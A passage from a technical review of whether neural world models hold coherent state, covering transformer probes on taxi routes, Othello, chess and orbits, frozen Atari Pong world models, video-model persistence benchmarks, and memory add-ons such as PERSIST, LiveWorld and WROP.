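In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on forces from thousands of simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best reproduces a set of numbers, to the model's predictions for five samples of systems. The search returned a different formula for each sample, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when they applied it to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

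A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so no observer could infer the force from the orbit alone. To allow for this, the experiment included two true force values from each test system in the training data. A further version, with two bodies of comparable mass, still produced the wrong law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

Symbolic regression returns some formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, and small differences between samples can then change which formula fits best, so the five formulas are probably not five laws stored in the network. The experiment does show that the search found no single law that fit the network's force predictions, although the network predicted orbits almost perfectly.

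*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies to this study and attributes the network's failure to missing inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that determine how a network generalises. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. The reply finds that true positions are hard to read linearly from symbols learned this way. It reports that transformers trained on prediction can learn the Newtonian model, but only once their designers give them general biases towards smoothness and stability in space and towards the recent past. It also reports that the length of the context controls which world model they learn.

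The 2025 study also applied the same-state and different-state tests to how networks learn a new task. Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and checked its answers on other move sequences, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. Sequences that reach the same board should get the same answer, and different boards should often get different ones. A perfect score on each test is 1. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for the same board and 0.62 for different boards, while a transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84.

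The trained networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. This is natural, because training rewards a network for predicting the next move whether or not it represents the rest of the board correctly.

### Five frozen models of Pong

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested five world models, including DreamerV3, that, unlike the networks above, were built as simulators for agents. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and the final score runs from −21 to 21. Each agent learns by repeatedly playing the real game, updating its world model on the results, and practising inside that model. The paper judges the world models against the real game.

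Lu and colleagues reproduced the five agents, froze their world models, and connected each model to a policy trained separately in real Pong. The rollouts had been consistent under the agents' own policies, but under the separate policy they contained errors. Balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle vanished, and one model stopped responding properly to actions.

They then trained new policies from scratch inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game:

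| World model | Original agent's score | New policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The scores are stronger evidence than the images, because each new policy took the same kind of input as the original, and only DIAMOND's policies took images. The researchers repeated the experiment on 26 Atari games with every model except DIAMOND, which required too much compute. The new policies did worse in 22 or 23 games for three of the models and in all 26 for STORM.

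Each result comes from a single training run. STORM's failures may also be due to a breakdown in policy training, since its new policy scored 0 in the game Krull, where random play averages about 1,600.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model of this kind only has to be accurate near what the agent is currently doing, because fresh data from the real game keep correcting it. To test this, they froze the world models partway through training and kept training the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER declined less, but Simulus did not decline and STORM's results showed no consistent pattern. The explanation therefore accounts for at most part of the gap.

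They also tried a repair. Their training method adds a penalty for errors in the pixels that show the ball:

loss = original loss + λ × (mean squared error over the ball's pixels)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. On the same recorded games, the penalty raised the scores of policies trained on the models' images by 6 to 12 points for every model except STORM, where the score stayed at −21. The best average score was still only −1.0. The method also requires someone to know in advance which objects matter, and it has no obvious equivalent for rules that don't correspond to a region of the image.

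### One network, several implied worlds

A network is inconsistent across contexts if its answers about a state depend on the steps that led there. A taxi network may allow a turn at an intersection after one approach and reject the same turn after another. No single map fits both answers, even if the network gives correct directions for every route that people usually take. Similarly, the chess network trained on human games mostly follows the rules in positions that people reach but often breaks them in others.

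Accuracy on ordinary test data can't reveal this, because the test routes resemble the training routes. Even the random-walk taxi network made valid routes only about 80 per cent of the time when the endpoints were chosen at random, compared with at least 95 per cent when they were like those in training.

Inconsistency matters most for interventional queries, which often concern actions that are rare in the recordings. It also makes correction harder. Suppose the household robot can enter the kitchen from the hall or the garden, and its world model treats the kitchen as a different room depending on the entrance. If someone corrects its prediction about a blocked cupboard after it enters from the hall, the prediction may not change when it enters from the garden. The experiments on taxis and chess did not test corrections, so it is unknown how often a correction would fail to carry over.

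### Whether scale or variety helps

All these networks are small by current standards, with about 10 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. A larger network with broader training might be more coherent. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a unique answer, but it passed the same-state test 21 per cent of the time and reproduced 56 per cent of real differences. The best same-state score, from a version of Qwen 1.5, was 53 per cent. These systems are now several generations old, so the results are poor evidence about current ones.

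The variety of the taxi routes seems to have mattered more than their number or the size of the network. The random-walk network did best, though it also had the most data. The network trained with simulated traffic had the same 1.5 billion parameters and ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, yet it did no better overall.

The same result is stronger in Othello. A network trained on championship games scored 0 on the same-state test, while one trained on random games scored 98 per cent, and at least 99 per cent on both measures of the different-state test. When the experimenters replaced 10 per cent of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the championship-trained network completed 5 per cent of games without an error and the random-trained network completed 97 per cent. A transformer can thus learn a nearly coherent model of a small world if its training covers that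 world widely. But the label experiment of 2025 shows that a network can predict legal moves well and still make little use of the board when it learns a new task.

Random data helped less in chess. Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million raised the average length of a game against the search from 21 moves to 52, but the search still nearly always succeeded. Chess has far more possible positions than the taxi map has intersections, and even 10 million random games cover only a tiny fraction of those positions.

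Architecture also matters. Vafa and colleagues ran the label experiment on several kinds of network trained on a simple world, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a memory at every step, and a transformer both predicted legal moves every time. But the LSTM scored 0.78 for the same position and 0.92 for different positions, while the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The scores generally fell as the line grew from two positions to five, so these networks had trouble with states even in a world of only five positions.

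## Look-away tests of video models

A video world model outputs only frames, so investigators can't check it street by street as they can the map implied by a taxi network. To test whether the model keeps track of things outside the frame, they have it show a scene, turn the camera away or block the view, and then return to the scene. They compare the returned view with what should be there. This tests persistence within one session, over an unobserved stretch that usually lasts seconds.

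The correct output depends on whether the scene should have changed while out of view. Suppose the household robot's camera shows a closed box beside a burning candle, turns to the window for a while and turns back. The box should look the same, but the candle should be shorter. A model that copies its first frame gets the box right and the candle wrong. Preserving a static scene and continuing an event off camera are therefore separate abilities, and a high score for one is weak evidence of the other.

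### Keeping things as they were

The simplest requirement is that an object comes back at all. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memobench* with 360 reference clips in which an object undergoes some change, leaves the view and returns. They rendered 196 clips in a game engine and filmed the other 164, which show 30 physical processes such as dissolving, burning and foaming. Ten models each generated four to five seconds of video from the first frame, a text description and, if the model accepts one, the camera's path. In the rendered scenes, the object is out of view for roughly 1.5 to 2 of those seconds.

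An image-recognition network then searches the frames after the return for the named object:

reappearance score = share of frames in which it finds the object × its average confidence in those frames

An object found in 70 per cent of the frames with a confidence of 0.8 would score 0.56. HY-WorldPlay, a camera-controlled model from Tencent, had the highest score, 0.582. LingBot-World, from the robotics company Robbyant, was second with 0.381.

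Although the clips show changing objects, this score measures only the static ability. The recognition network checks only for a candle, so one that has not burned down counts as much as one that has. The absolute scores also depend on the wording given to the network. On a sample of 30 clips, LingBot-World scored 0.462 with the original description of the object, but 0.168 when Chen and colleagues put "a photo of" in front of it. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than how close their scores are to 1.

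*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures static memory in more detail, over clips of 20 to 34 seconds. It has 260 cases, of which 200 are static and show people, objects or surroundings. The camera turns away and back two or three times, or travels around a square. Seven measures cover faces, clothing and general appearance, the look and outline of objects, and the look, depth and three-dimensional layout of the surroundings. The benchmark compares every return with the opening view, so the scores reflect all the slow drift since the start. A person or object that can't be found on a return scores zero for that return.

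HY-WorldPlay led all nine models on all seven measures, with 0.879 for the appearance of objects and 0.828 for faces. Another model, Evoke, had the next best scores on these two measures, 0.710 and 0.550.

### Repeated returns

A model that preserves a scene when the camera first returns to it may not do so on later returns. When the camera turned away and back three times, the average score for object appearance fell by 0.229 between the first return and the third. The scores for facial identity and object outline fell by 0.217 and 0.205. Models differed widely. In a test with two returns, HY-WorldPlay's score for object appearance fell from 0.928 to 0.922, while LingBot-World's fell from 0.605 to 0.279.

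Part of the reason is probably that these models generate video in segments, each based on frames they have already generated. If a wardrobe comes back with a different door on the first return, the model generates the second return partly from frames that show the wrong door. But the camera also drifts, and a wardrobe seen from the wrong angle will score badly even if it hasn't changed. The camera's rotation error, relative to the turn it was supposed to make, grew from 0.43 on the first return to 0.53 on the third.

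To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on clips with evidence that the target had left the view and come back, and some decay remained in every version of the check. For surroundings, they required the camera to turn at least 30 degrees away and return to within 30 degrees of its first direction. The fall in visual similarity was then 0.152, compared with 0.161 before, but it was 0.116 when the camera had to return to within 15 degrees. For objects, they kept only clips in which a tracker found every target on every return, and the fall in appearance shrank from 0.229 to 0.158. That filter also removes the worst cases of forgetting, in which the object vanished altogether, so 0.158 may be too low.

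The direction of the camera's second trip also matters. The similarity of the surroundings fell by 0.152 more when the camera turned left and right and then up and down than when it repeated the left–right turn. The additional drop was 0.368 for LingBot-World and 0.002 for Evoke. Whether a model preserves a room can evidently depend on how the camera moves, which would be unexpected if the model used a complete map of the room.

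### Letting events run on

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) focus on things that change while out of view instead of things that stay the same. Their benchmark, StEvo-Bench, has 225 tasks, each with a starting image and a text that sets a process going, such as water pouring into a glass or a hand tipping the first domino. To interrupt the view, they prompt text-controlled video generators to show cardboard being held up, a curtain dropping or the lights going off. They give camera-controlled models a path that swings away from the object and back.

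The scoring has two stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that can answer questions about video, first checks that the process began and that the object was hidden while it was under way. Ma and colleagues exclude clips that fail either check. For the remaining clips, Gemini judges whether the process advanced while hidden, whether the video is physically plausible, and whether it is coherent, meaning that the same object and scene come back. A clip succeeds only if it passes all three. Results for six of the nine models were:

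| Model | Process advanced | Plausible | Coherent | Success (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 7.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0% | 72.2% | 88.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-World | 3.4% | 40.7% | 76.3% | 0% |

The other three models succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of clips. All four camera-controlled models, including the last three in the table, had a success rate of zero. HY-WorldPlay had the best coherence but never advanced a process, which shows why static and dynamic tests have to be separate.

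When Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro generated these processes in full view, the process advanced in 85 per cent of clips and 46 per cent succeeded overall, so the models' failures don't come from not knowing how such processes go. In the same comparison, the figures with the view interrupted were 17 and 12 per cent. Ma and colleagues do not explain why the 12 per cent is higher than either model's success rate in the main results, but the difference is small compared with the drop from 46. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve deflated normally while the lights were on and stopped deflating when they went out.

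Camera-controlled models mostly froze the scene as the camera turned. When they did continue an event, they tended not to follow the camera command. In one clip, the camera was supposed to turn right but tilted up to follow a rocket taking off. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because footage with elaborate camera movements often comes from renderings of static scenes. A model trained on such footage could learn to keep the scene still whenever the camera turns. They have not tested this explanation.

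### Size, and the kind of change

In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined whether larger models do better, as part of WRBench, a benchmark of 9,600 videos from 23 models. In a typical case, a cat is supposed to jump from the floor onto the bed while the camera is turned away, and should be there when the camera returns. A vision-language model then answers yes-or-no questions about what the camera shows. The score is the average probability it gives to the correct answers, so a score of 0.66 doesn't mean that the cat reached the bed in 66 per cent of videos.

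Two versions of Wan-Fun 2.1, a camera-controlled generator, give the cleanest comparison of model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 0.66 for the state of objects that came back into view, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.62. A similar pair from the next generation scored 0.66 and 0.65. Lu and colleagues conclude that ordinary scaling will not produce worlds that keep changing while out of view.

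These scores are reasonable evidence that ten times the parameters brought no large improvement, but weak evidence that they made the model worse. The scores cover only clips in which the object left the view and came back recognisably. The reported rates imply about 70 such clips for the small version and 90 for the large one, and the two sets are not the same. The difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance or to the large version bringing back some harder objects.

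WRBench's events reveal more than its comparison of sizes. Lu and colleagues crossed two factors, whether something moves to a new place and whether something changes where it is, as when a person folds a blanket. Averaged over all models, the scores for returned state were:

| | Nothing changes in place | Something changes in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0.618 | 0.547 |
| Something moves | 0.668 | 0.603 |

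Video models have more trouble with objects that change in place than with objects that move. In one clip, a cup that should have been knocked over was still upright when it came back into view, as if the model had replayed its last view of it. Lu and colleagues suggest that changes in place are harder because they don't give the model a new position, relative to the rest of the room, to guide what it generates.

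But the score is only 0.618 when nothing moves or changes, where freezing the scene would be correct. So most of the gap between these scores and 1 can't come from events that stopped when the camera turned away. It may come from poorly drawn objects or from a judge that is rarely certain.

### The model that keeps and the model that moves

WorldMemBench measures both abilities in the same models. Each of its 60 dynamic cases specifies an initial state, an action and an expected next state. Eight yes-or-no questions then cover whether the event has progressed on return, whether its effects persist or have been undone, whether the final state is right, and whether cause and effect make sense. The results for HY-WorldPlay and LingBot-World are almost a mirror image:

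| Measure | HY-WorldPlay | LingBot-World |
|---|---|---|
| Facial identity | 0.828 | 0.393 |
| Object appearance | 0.879 | 0.448 |
| Look of the surroundings | 0.947 | 0.728 |
| Dynamic memory | 0.294 | 0.808 |

LingBot-World has the highest dynamic score of the nine models. Because of how that score is built, we cannot conclude that HY-WorldPlay retains scenes by keeping them static, or that its events stop when the camera turns away.

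Before the eight questions count, the judge decides whether the event visibly begins in the opening shot, while the camera is still on it. If it doesn't, the clip scores zero on all eight. The dynamic score is therefore a product:

dynamic score = share of events that start × average score on the events that start

For the two models this gives

HY-WorldPlay: 19/60 × 0.928 = 0.294

LingBot-World: 56/60 × 0.866 = 0.808

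HY-WorldPlay's low score comes almost entirely from failing to start the requested event before the camera turns away. When asked for a person slicing a pepper, such a model may show a person holding a knife over a pepper without moving. This is a serious fault in a simulator, but it is a failure to follow an instruction rather than a failure of memory, because nothing has been hidden yet. On the 19 events that HY-WorldPlay did start, its answers were right 93 per cent of the time.

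Zhou and colleagues publish this breakdown and keep the combined score as a measure of the whole process, which is sensible for choosing a model. They warn against ranking models by the second factor, because each model is scored on different events. HY-WorldPlay may have started only the easy ones, and Matrix-Game 3 scored 0.917 but started only three events. A fair comparison of memory would use events that both models had started, and Zhou and colleagues do not report one. The breakdown does show that some models have trouble after an event starts. Matrix-Game 3.5 scored 0.625 on the 23 events it started, and SANA-WM scored 0.711 on 35.

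### Cameras that stay put

A model can also appear to have a good memory because its camera hardly moves. In MemoBench, LTX-Video, a generator without camera control, came first on questions about the continuity of memory and had the best score for keeping an object's identity, 81.6 out of 100. HY-WorldPlay was next on identity at 61.5. But LTX-Video scored 17 out of 100 for following the camera's path, and the object had often never left the picture. A still image would score even higher on such memory measures.

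Conversely, a model can follow the camera path closely and still score low on reappearance, so neither score means much alone. On 80 clips with a turn of at least 90 degrees, Stable Virtual Camera, a system designed to show static scenes from new viewpoints, scored 92 out of 100 for following the path but 0.012 for reappearance. LingBot-World followed the path less exactly, scoring 75, but scored 0.281 for reappearance.

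Lu and colleagues deal with the problem by scoring only videos in which an object left, came back and was recognisable. Only 2,073 of their 9,600 videos, or 22 per cent, qualified. The share ranged from 1 per cent for a generator steered only by text to 73 per cent for GEN3C, which builds a three-dimensional record of the scene from a source video. This rule prevents videos with a still camera from raising a model's score, but it leaves some models with very few clips. The two versions of LingBot-World scored 0.66 and 0.73 for returned state, among the highest results in the study, but these scores are also among the least certain because each version had only about 30 clips.

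StEvo-Bench has a similar check, with a similar drawback. Gemini judged that LingBot-World hid the object properly in 36 per cent of clips and CogVideoX 1.5 in 22 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Veo 3. The success rates for LingBot-World and CogVideoX 1.5 are therefore based on a minority of the tasks, and those tasks may not be typical.

### How far to trust the judges

All four benchmarks use automatic judges, and each group checked its judge against people. For StEvo-Bench, three annotators labelled 180 videos. Gemini, the judge, agreed with an annotator 80 per cent of the time on whether a process had advanced, and the annotators agreed with each other 75 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as good as a person, but most clips show no progress, so two raters who usually answer "no" will often agree. On a measure that gives both answers equal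 weight, where chance is 0.5, Gemini scored 0.64 and the annotators 0.62. Even people find it hard to tell whether a mattress has deflated a little further. Errors in judging can't explain the gap between 17 and 85 per cent, but the gap between 3 and 0 per cent is too small to interpret.

In WRBench, people compared pairs of videos that the judge also scored. For the state of returned objects, the judge clearly preferred the video that people didn't in 8 of 136 pairs, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's preferences. That is enough agreement to compare models with clearly different scores, but not to rank models whose scores differ by 0.04.

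MemoBench's question-answering judge agreed with people on 93 per cent of 96 questions. The questions were about the reference clips, in which the object behaves correctly, so the figure doesn't measure how well the judge assesses the melted and duplicated objects in generated video.

On WorldMemBench's static measures, the video people preferred also had the higher automatic score in 79 to 93 per cent of the pairs where people had a clear preference. The dynamic score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's scores over 50 videos, but only 0.40 on the questions about cause and physics. Annotators had to give zero whenever an event had not started, so some of the 0.73 may reflect agreement about the opening shot, which is the easiest part to judge.

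### Where the benchmarks disagree

Several of the studies tested the same two models, though not always in the same version or with the same settings:

| Measure | HY-WorldPlay | LingBot-World |
|---|---|---|
| MemoBench, object reappears | 0.582 | 0.381 |
| WorldMemBench, object appearance | 0.879 | 0.448 |
| WRBench, returned state | 0.60 | 0.66–0.73 |
| StEvo-Bench, process advanced while hidden | 0% | 3.4% |
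| WorldMemBench, dynamic memory | 0.294 | 0.808 |

HY-WorldPlay does better than LingBot-World on static memory in both StEvo-Bench and WorldMemBench, but the two benchmarks' results on events are hard to reconcile. In StEvo-Bench, both models almost never advance a process while it is out of view, whereas in WorldMemBench, LingBot-World usually does, as does HY-WorldPlay on the few events it starts.

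StEvo-Bench and WorldMemBench use different tasks and judges, but their different scoring rules probably matter more. StEvo-Bench counts a clip only if three runs of the judge all agree that the process moved on while the object was out of sight. WorldMemBench checks that an event starts, but Zhou and colleagues describe no comparable check that it then left the view. Their judge receives the planned timing of the camera's turn, so a clip in which the camera stays still and the candle burns down in plain sight could score well. This is a real concern for LingBot-World, which often failed to hide the object in StEvo-Bench and had the least precise camera of all the controllable models in WRBench. However, it turned at least 30 degrees away in 99 per cent of the returns that Zhou and colleagues checked in their static scenes, so it doesn't ignore the camera in general.

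A second difference is that the judge's instructions for WorldMemBench allow some questions about what happens after the camera returns. An event that paused while hidden and then resumed could earn points on these questions but would count as a failure on StEvo-Bench. Such a pause would also fit Lu and colleagues' main complaint, that objects return in the state in which the camera left them.

Both explanations are guesses until someone scores the same videos under both rules. WorldMemBench and LingBot-World share several contributors, which is another reason for an independent group to do the scoring.

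### What the pictures leave open

The title of the WRBench paper claims that current world models lack a persistent state core. The evidence comes from the frames the models generate, and none of the four studies reports searching for such a state in the models' internal activity. A model could represent the melting candle and still draw the old one because a learned tendency to copy earlier frames overrides that representation. Similarly, V-JEPA 2's predictions carried traces of a hidden ball even though the standard comparison indicated an empty scene. Changing which earlier frames LingBot-World's second version could read also changed its scores, with the same weights, so a low score may reflect a failure to retrieve information as well as a failure to keep it. The distinction may not matter to someone who needs a simulator, since the picture is wrong in both cases, but it matters to an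 engineer deciding whether to repair the memory or the part that reads it.

High scores are also open to doubt. In these tests, the camera generally returns to the view in the model's first image, and the text describing the event covers the whole clip. A model can therefore get the box right from the image, and the cat on the bed right from the text, without tracking either while it was out of view. When Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-World, it had access to everything it had generated since the start, so its successes show what half a minute of context can hold, but not whether any of it would persist into a new session.

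A test could remove both aids. The opening image would show two identical closed boxes and a ball, and the text would say only that somebody puts the ball in a box. The model would have to show the ball going into one box, turn the camera away, and later show the same box being opened. None of the four benchmarks is built around details like which box holds the ball, which only the model's own earlier frames could supply.

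## Added memory and what developers of deployed systems report

Engineers have tried several ways to help video models retain what the camera no longer shows. Some give the model more of its past frames or select those frames more carefully. Others add a three-dimensional record of the scene, simulate hidden events separately, or train the model on clips with many hidden objects.

### Choosing which past frames to read

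The simplest remedy is a longer context, which keeps the opening view available when the camera returns to it. Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit by running the second version of LingBot-World under three rules for reading its own history, with the same weights, first frame, text, camera path and random seed each time. The model holds its video as a sequence of compressed segments and generates four at a time.

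- With full history, it could read every earlier segment.
- With recent frames only, it had 20 segments: 4 fixed ones, the 12 most recent and the 4 it was generating.
- With recent plus view-relevant frames, it also had 20: 4 fixed ones, the 4 most recent, 8 from earlier moments when the camera's field of view overlapped with the current one, and the 4 it was generating.

Each rule produced 660 videos of 493 frames:

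| Measure | Full history | Recent only | Recent plus view-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial identity | 0.534 | 0.392 | 0.547 |
| Object appearance | 0.564 | 0.426 | 0.531 |
| Look of the surroundings | 0.694 | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| 3D layout of the surroundings | 0.253 | 0.235 | 0.287 |
| Dynamic memory | 0.696 | 0.690 | 0.748 |
| Time per video | 322 s | 260 s | 263 s |

Eight well-chosen segments provided nearly all the benefit of the full history in 18 per cent less time. Reading only recent frames was just as fast but considerably reduced the model's memory for faces and objects. It made almost no difference to dynamic memory, the score for events that should continue off camera. View-relevant frames appeared to do slightly better on that score, but the difference of 0.05 over 60 videos amounts to about three events.

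Part of the gain for surroundings may come from the camera reaching the intended viewpoint more often with view-relevant frames (65 per cent of returns) than with full history (58 per cent). Full history was still slightly better for the appearance and outline of objects.

A longer context can fail to help even when it contains the right frame. *Persistent Computational State* (Lin, 2026) describes an explanation presented with WorldTrace, a memory scheme, that many models mark each stored frame with its distance in time but cannot use distances longer than those in their training. WorldTrace gives summaries of old frames new positions within the range used in training. This improved recall of earlier scenes by 19.5 per cent on the video model Matrix-Game 2.0, without retraining.

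Conversely, information can outlast the frames that first contained it. Matrix-Game 2.0 takes only the last six frames as input. Lin ran it from two different opening frames with identical actions, and the two videos still differed after 27 frames, and also when the camera turned away for 18 frames and came back. Each new frame depends on the one before, so the opening frame still affects the video after it has left the context. The experiment doesn't show that the model redrew the opening view correctly.

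Even a well-chosen frame may be out of date, and it shows a place from only one side. Finding the right frame also gets harder as more frames are stored.

### A three-dimensional state

A video game avoids these problems by keeping a model of the scene and drawing each frame from it. Garcin, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixel Histories*, trained a system called PERSIST to do something similar in Luanti, an open-source game that resembles Minecraft. PERSIST represents the player's surroundings as a cube of 48 × 48 × 48 blocks, each with a label such as water or stone, and the camera as ten numbers for its position, direction and field of view. Each step works as follows:

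1. A network generates a new cube from recent cubes, frames and camera positions and the player's action.
2. Another network predicts where the camera will be.
3. A geometric calculation projects the cube onto the screen and lists the blocks behind each part of the picture in order of depth.
4. A last network draws the frame, using this list as its main guide and adding texture and lighting.

A tree behind the player therefore stays in the cube while it is off screen. When the camera turns around, the projection reads the tree from its position in the cube.

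Garcin and colleagues compared PERSIST with two models that they trained on the same 460 hours of play: Oasis, which reads recent frames, and WorldMem, which retrieves old frames by camera position. Oasis uses the same kind of network as PERSIST's last step, so it also shows roughly what happens without the cube. The scores are Fréchet video distances, for which lower is better:

| Model | First 200 frames | First 600 frames |
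|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 409 | 875 |
| WorldMem | 358 | not reported |
| PERSIST, cube left at low resolution | 216 | 247 |
| PERSIST, smaller cube network | 159 | 179 |
| PERSIST | 129 | 148 |
| PERSIST, given the true starting cube | 80 | 104 |

WorldMem started with 400 real frames in its memory and PERSIST with one, so the comparison if anything favours WorldMem. But this distance compares groups of clips and doesn't measure whether a particular tree came back in its place. In a study more relevant to that question, 28 people rated the models' three-dimensional consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. PERSIST scored highest at 2.5, which is still far from convincing, followed by Oasis at 1.9 and WorldMem at 1.7.

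Because the cube changes at every step, events can continue out of view. In one example, a cave fills with water while the player looks elsewhere. In another, water flows onto the player from off screen. Garcin and colleagues report that this sometimes happens, but they do not measure how often.

The cube also allows a kind of correction. A user can pause the game, plant trees or change the terrain in the cube, and continue from the altered world. This changes one world at one moment, but not what the network has learned about trees in general.

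PERSIST predicts the whole cube afresh at every step rather than storing it, so a block survives only if the network keeps predicting it. Garcin and colleagues found that the cubes stayed coherent for several thousand steps, which is a few minutes of play at 24 frames per second. Blocks also drop out of memory when the player moves far enough away, since the cube reaches only about 24 blocks in each direction. Training requires the true cube for every frame, which a game engine can supply but a camera in a house can't. PERSIST does not yet run in real time.

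### Simulating what is out of sight

PERSIST updates everything near the player together. *LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the parts of a scene that stay still from the parts that move.

LiveWorld stores the background as a point cloud, a set of coloured 3D points that grows as the camera explores. When a vision-language model detects something that can move by itself, such as a person or a dog, the system places a virtual camera there, called a "monitor", that stays behind. A video generator then continues the scene from the monitor's viewpoint, following a text description of what the person or dog does next. LiveWorld converts the moving figure into points, adds them to the background, and draws the view from the user's camera.

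Duan and colleagues tested the system on 400 camera paths of about 16 seconds and removed one component at a time. A vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the events on screen matched the script:

| Version | Script followed, first return | Script followed, second return |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59% | 55% |
| No simulation out of sight | 19% | 14% |
| No background point cloud | 12% | 9% |
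| No earlier frames for reference | 39% | 22% |

Without the simulation, the background was only slightly less accurate, so the monitors mainly improve the moving figures. In a harder test, users watched videos with two hidden events, at least one involving a figure that entered midway. Both events succeeded in 26 per cent of videos with monitors and in none without them.

For these figures, the judge checks the video against the script, which specifies where the person walks or what the dog does. The test therefore shows that LiveWorld can carry out a scripted event while the camera is elsewhere, not that it can work out what would have happened. In ordinary use a vision-language model writes the script, so that model, not the video generator, does much of the predicting.

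LiveWorld runs at most three monitors and discards the one farthest from the user when it needs another. Events at different monitors can't affect each other. Each monitor stays where it is, and a sample script has the person remain "fully inside the frame". LiveWorld would therefore have difficulty with the household robot's problem, in which a person carries a box into the next room. A candle would probably not get a monitor, because the system looks for things that move by themselves.

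### Training on hidden objects

The remaining approach changes the training data instead of adding a memory store. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built WROP, a set of clips to teach a video model that hidden objects still exist and that solid objects do not pass through each other. They wrote 150 programs that each animate one kind of event, and produced 10,000 versions of each, or 1.5 million clips in total. The programs vary features such as the number of objects, their paths and how long they stay hidden, so that a model can't succeed by memorising one outcome.

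Every clip lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and has to generate the second, in which the important event happens. In one task, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. Each object has to reappear in its own box, so the model must link the object to its box rather than to a position on the screen.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-billion-parameter model, PWM-WROP, on these clips. Twenty people then compared 14 models' answers to 300 test questions without knowing which model had produced each answer. PWM-WROP came first among the four models that continue a video and third overall, although its picture was much smaller than its competitors'. It was rated 1,680, behind two commercial systems tied at 1,724. Under the usual interpretation of such ratings, people would prefer PWM-WROP's answer to that of either leader about 44 per cent of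 the time.

This is good evidence that the model is competitive on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it has learned object permanence in general, because all 300 questions come from the same 150 programs as the training clips. A ranking also doesn't show how often a model answers correctly, and it can't isolate the effect of the training data when the competing models differ in size, design and original training.

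The training changes only the weights, so the model still has to work out where a particular ball went from its context, which here is two and a half seconds of video. A learned tendency to keep hidden objects can also become too strong, as it did when Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on balls in boxes.

### What developers say of released systems

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world that a user can explore in real time. The company wrote in its August 2025 announcement, *Genie 3: A new frontier for world models*, that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back up to one minute. It added that this consistency emerged from training, without an explicit three-dimensional representation. It listed limits including a narrow range of actions, difficulty with several agents in one world, and sessions that last minutes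 rather than hours.

A claim of one minute of memory is different from a claim of several minutes of consistency. A model could keep a house looking the same for five minutes but lose a ball that had been out of view for two. Project Genie, the version that Google opened to some subscribers in January 2026, originally limited each exploration to 60 seconds, so users had little chance to check for such failures. Independent evidence is less favourable. When Ma and colleagues tested Genie 3, hidden processes hardly ever advanced.

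World Labs' Marble, released in November 2025, turns text, images or video into a three-dimensional scene that a user can export as a file and open in other software. The scene persists as any saved file does, so a box on a table will still be there in ten years. But the file records only shape and appearance, so other software would have to predict whether a ball falls out when someone tips the box. Garcin and colleagues similarly criticize explicit 3D scene generators in general, because a user can move around the scene but nothing in it moves.

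These claims and demonstrations are not controlled tests. The developer chooses what to show, and viewers cannot tell from a demonstration how many attempts failed or how well the same model would have done without its memory.

### What survives the end of a session

An exported file outlasts the session, but PERSIST's cube and LiveWorld's points, like a model's recent frames, disappear unless the software saves them. Lin argues that this explains much of the forgetting attributed to the models in benchmarks. Most software for running generative models was first built for language models. It clears its memory after each request, which is harmless if it can rebuild everything from the stored text. A video world model also depends on the random numbers it has drawn and sometimes on a bank of past frames. If the software discards these, it can't recompute them from the user's actions.

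Lin tested the argument on three research models by saving part of the running state, taking the model elsewhere, restoring the state and continuing. The smallest sufficient set differed greatly from one model to the next:

| Model | What has to be saved | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano | Last frame, state of the random-number generator | 1.4 MB |
| WorldMem | Bank of past frames, camera position, state of the generator | 185 KB, growing with each frame |
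| Matrix-Game 2.0 | Stored context with its time positions, state of the generator | 1.7 GB |

In all three, the continuation was bit-for-bit identical to that of a run that had never left. This was also true when Lin shut the program down and loaded the saved state into a new one. Changing only the random-number state altered the continuation, so the models were using what Lin had restored. With WorldMem, saving or restoring the state within the running program took about 0.012 milliseconds, while generating one step took 1.85 seconds.

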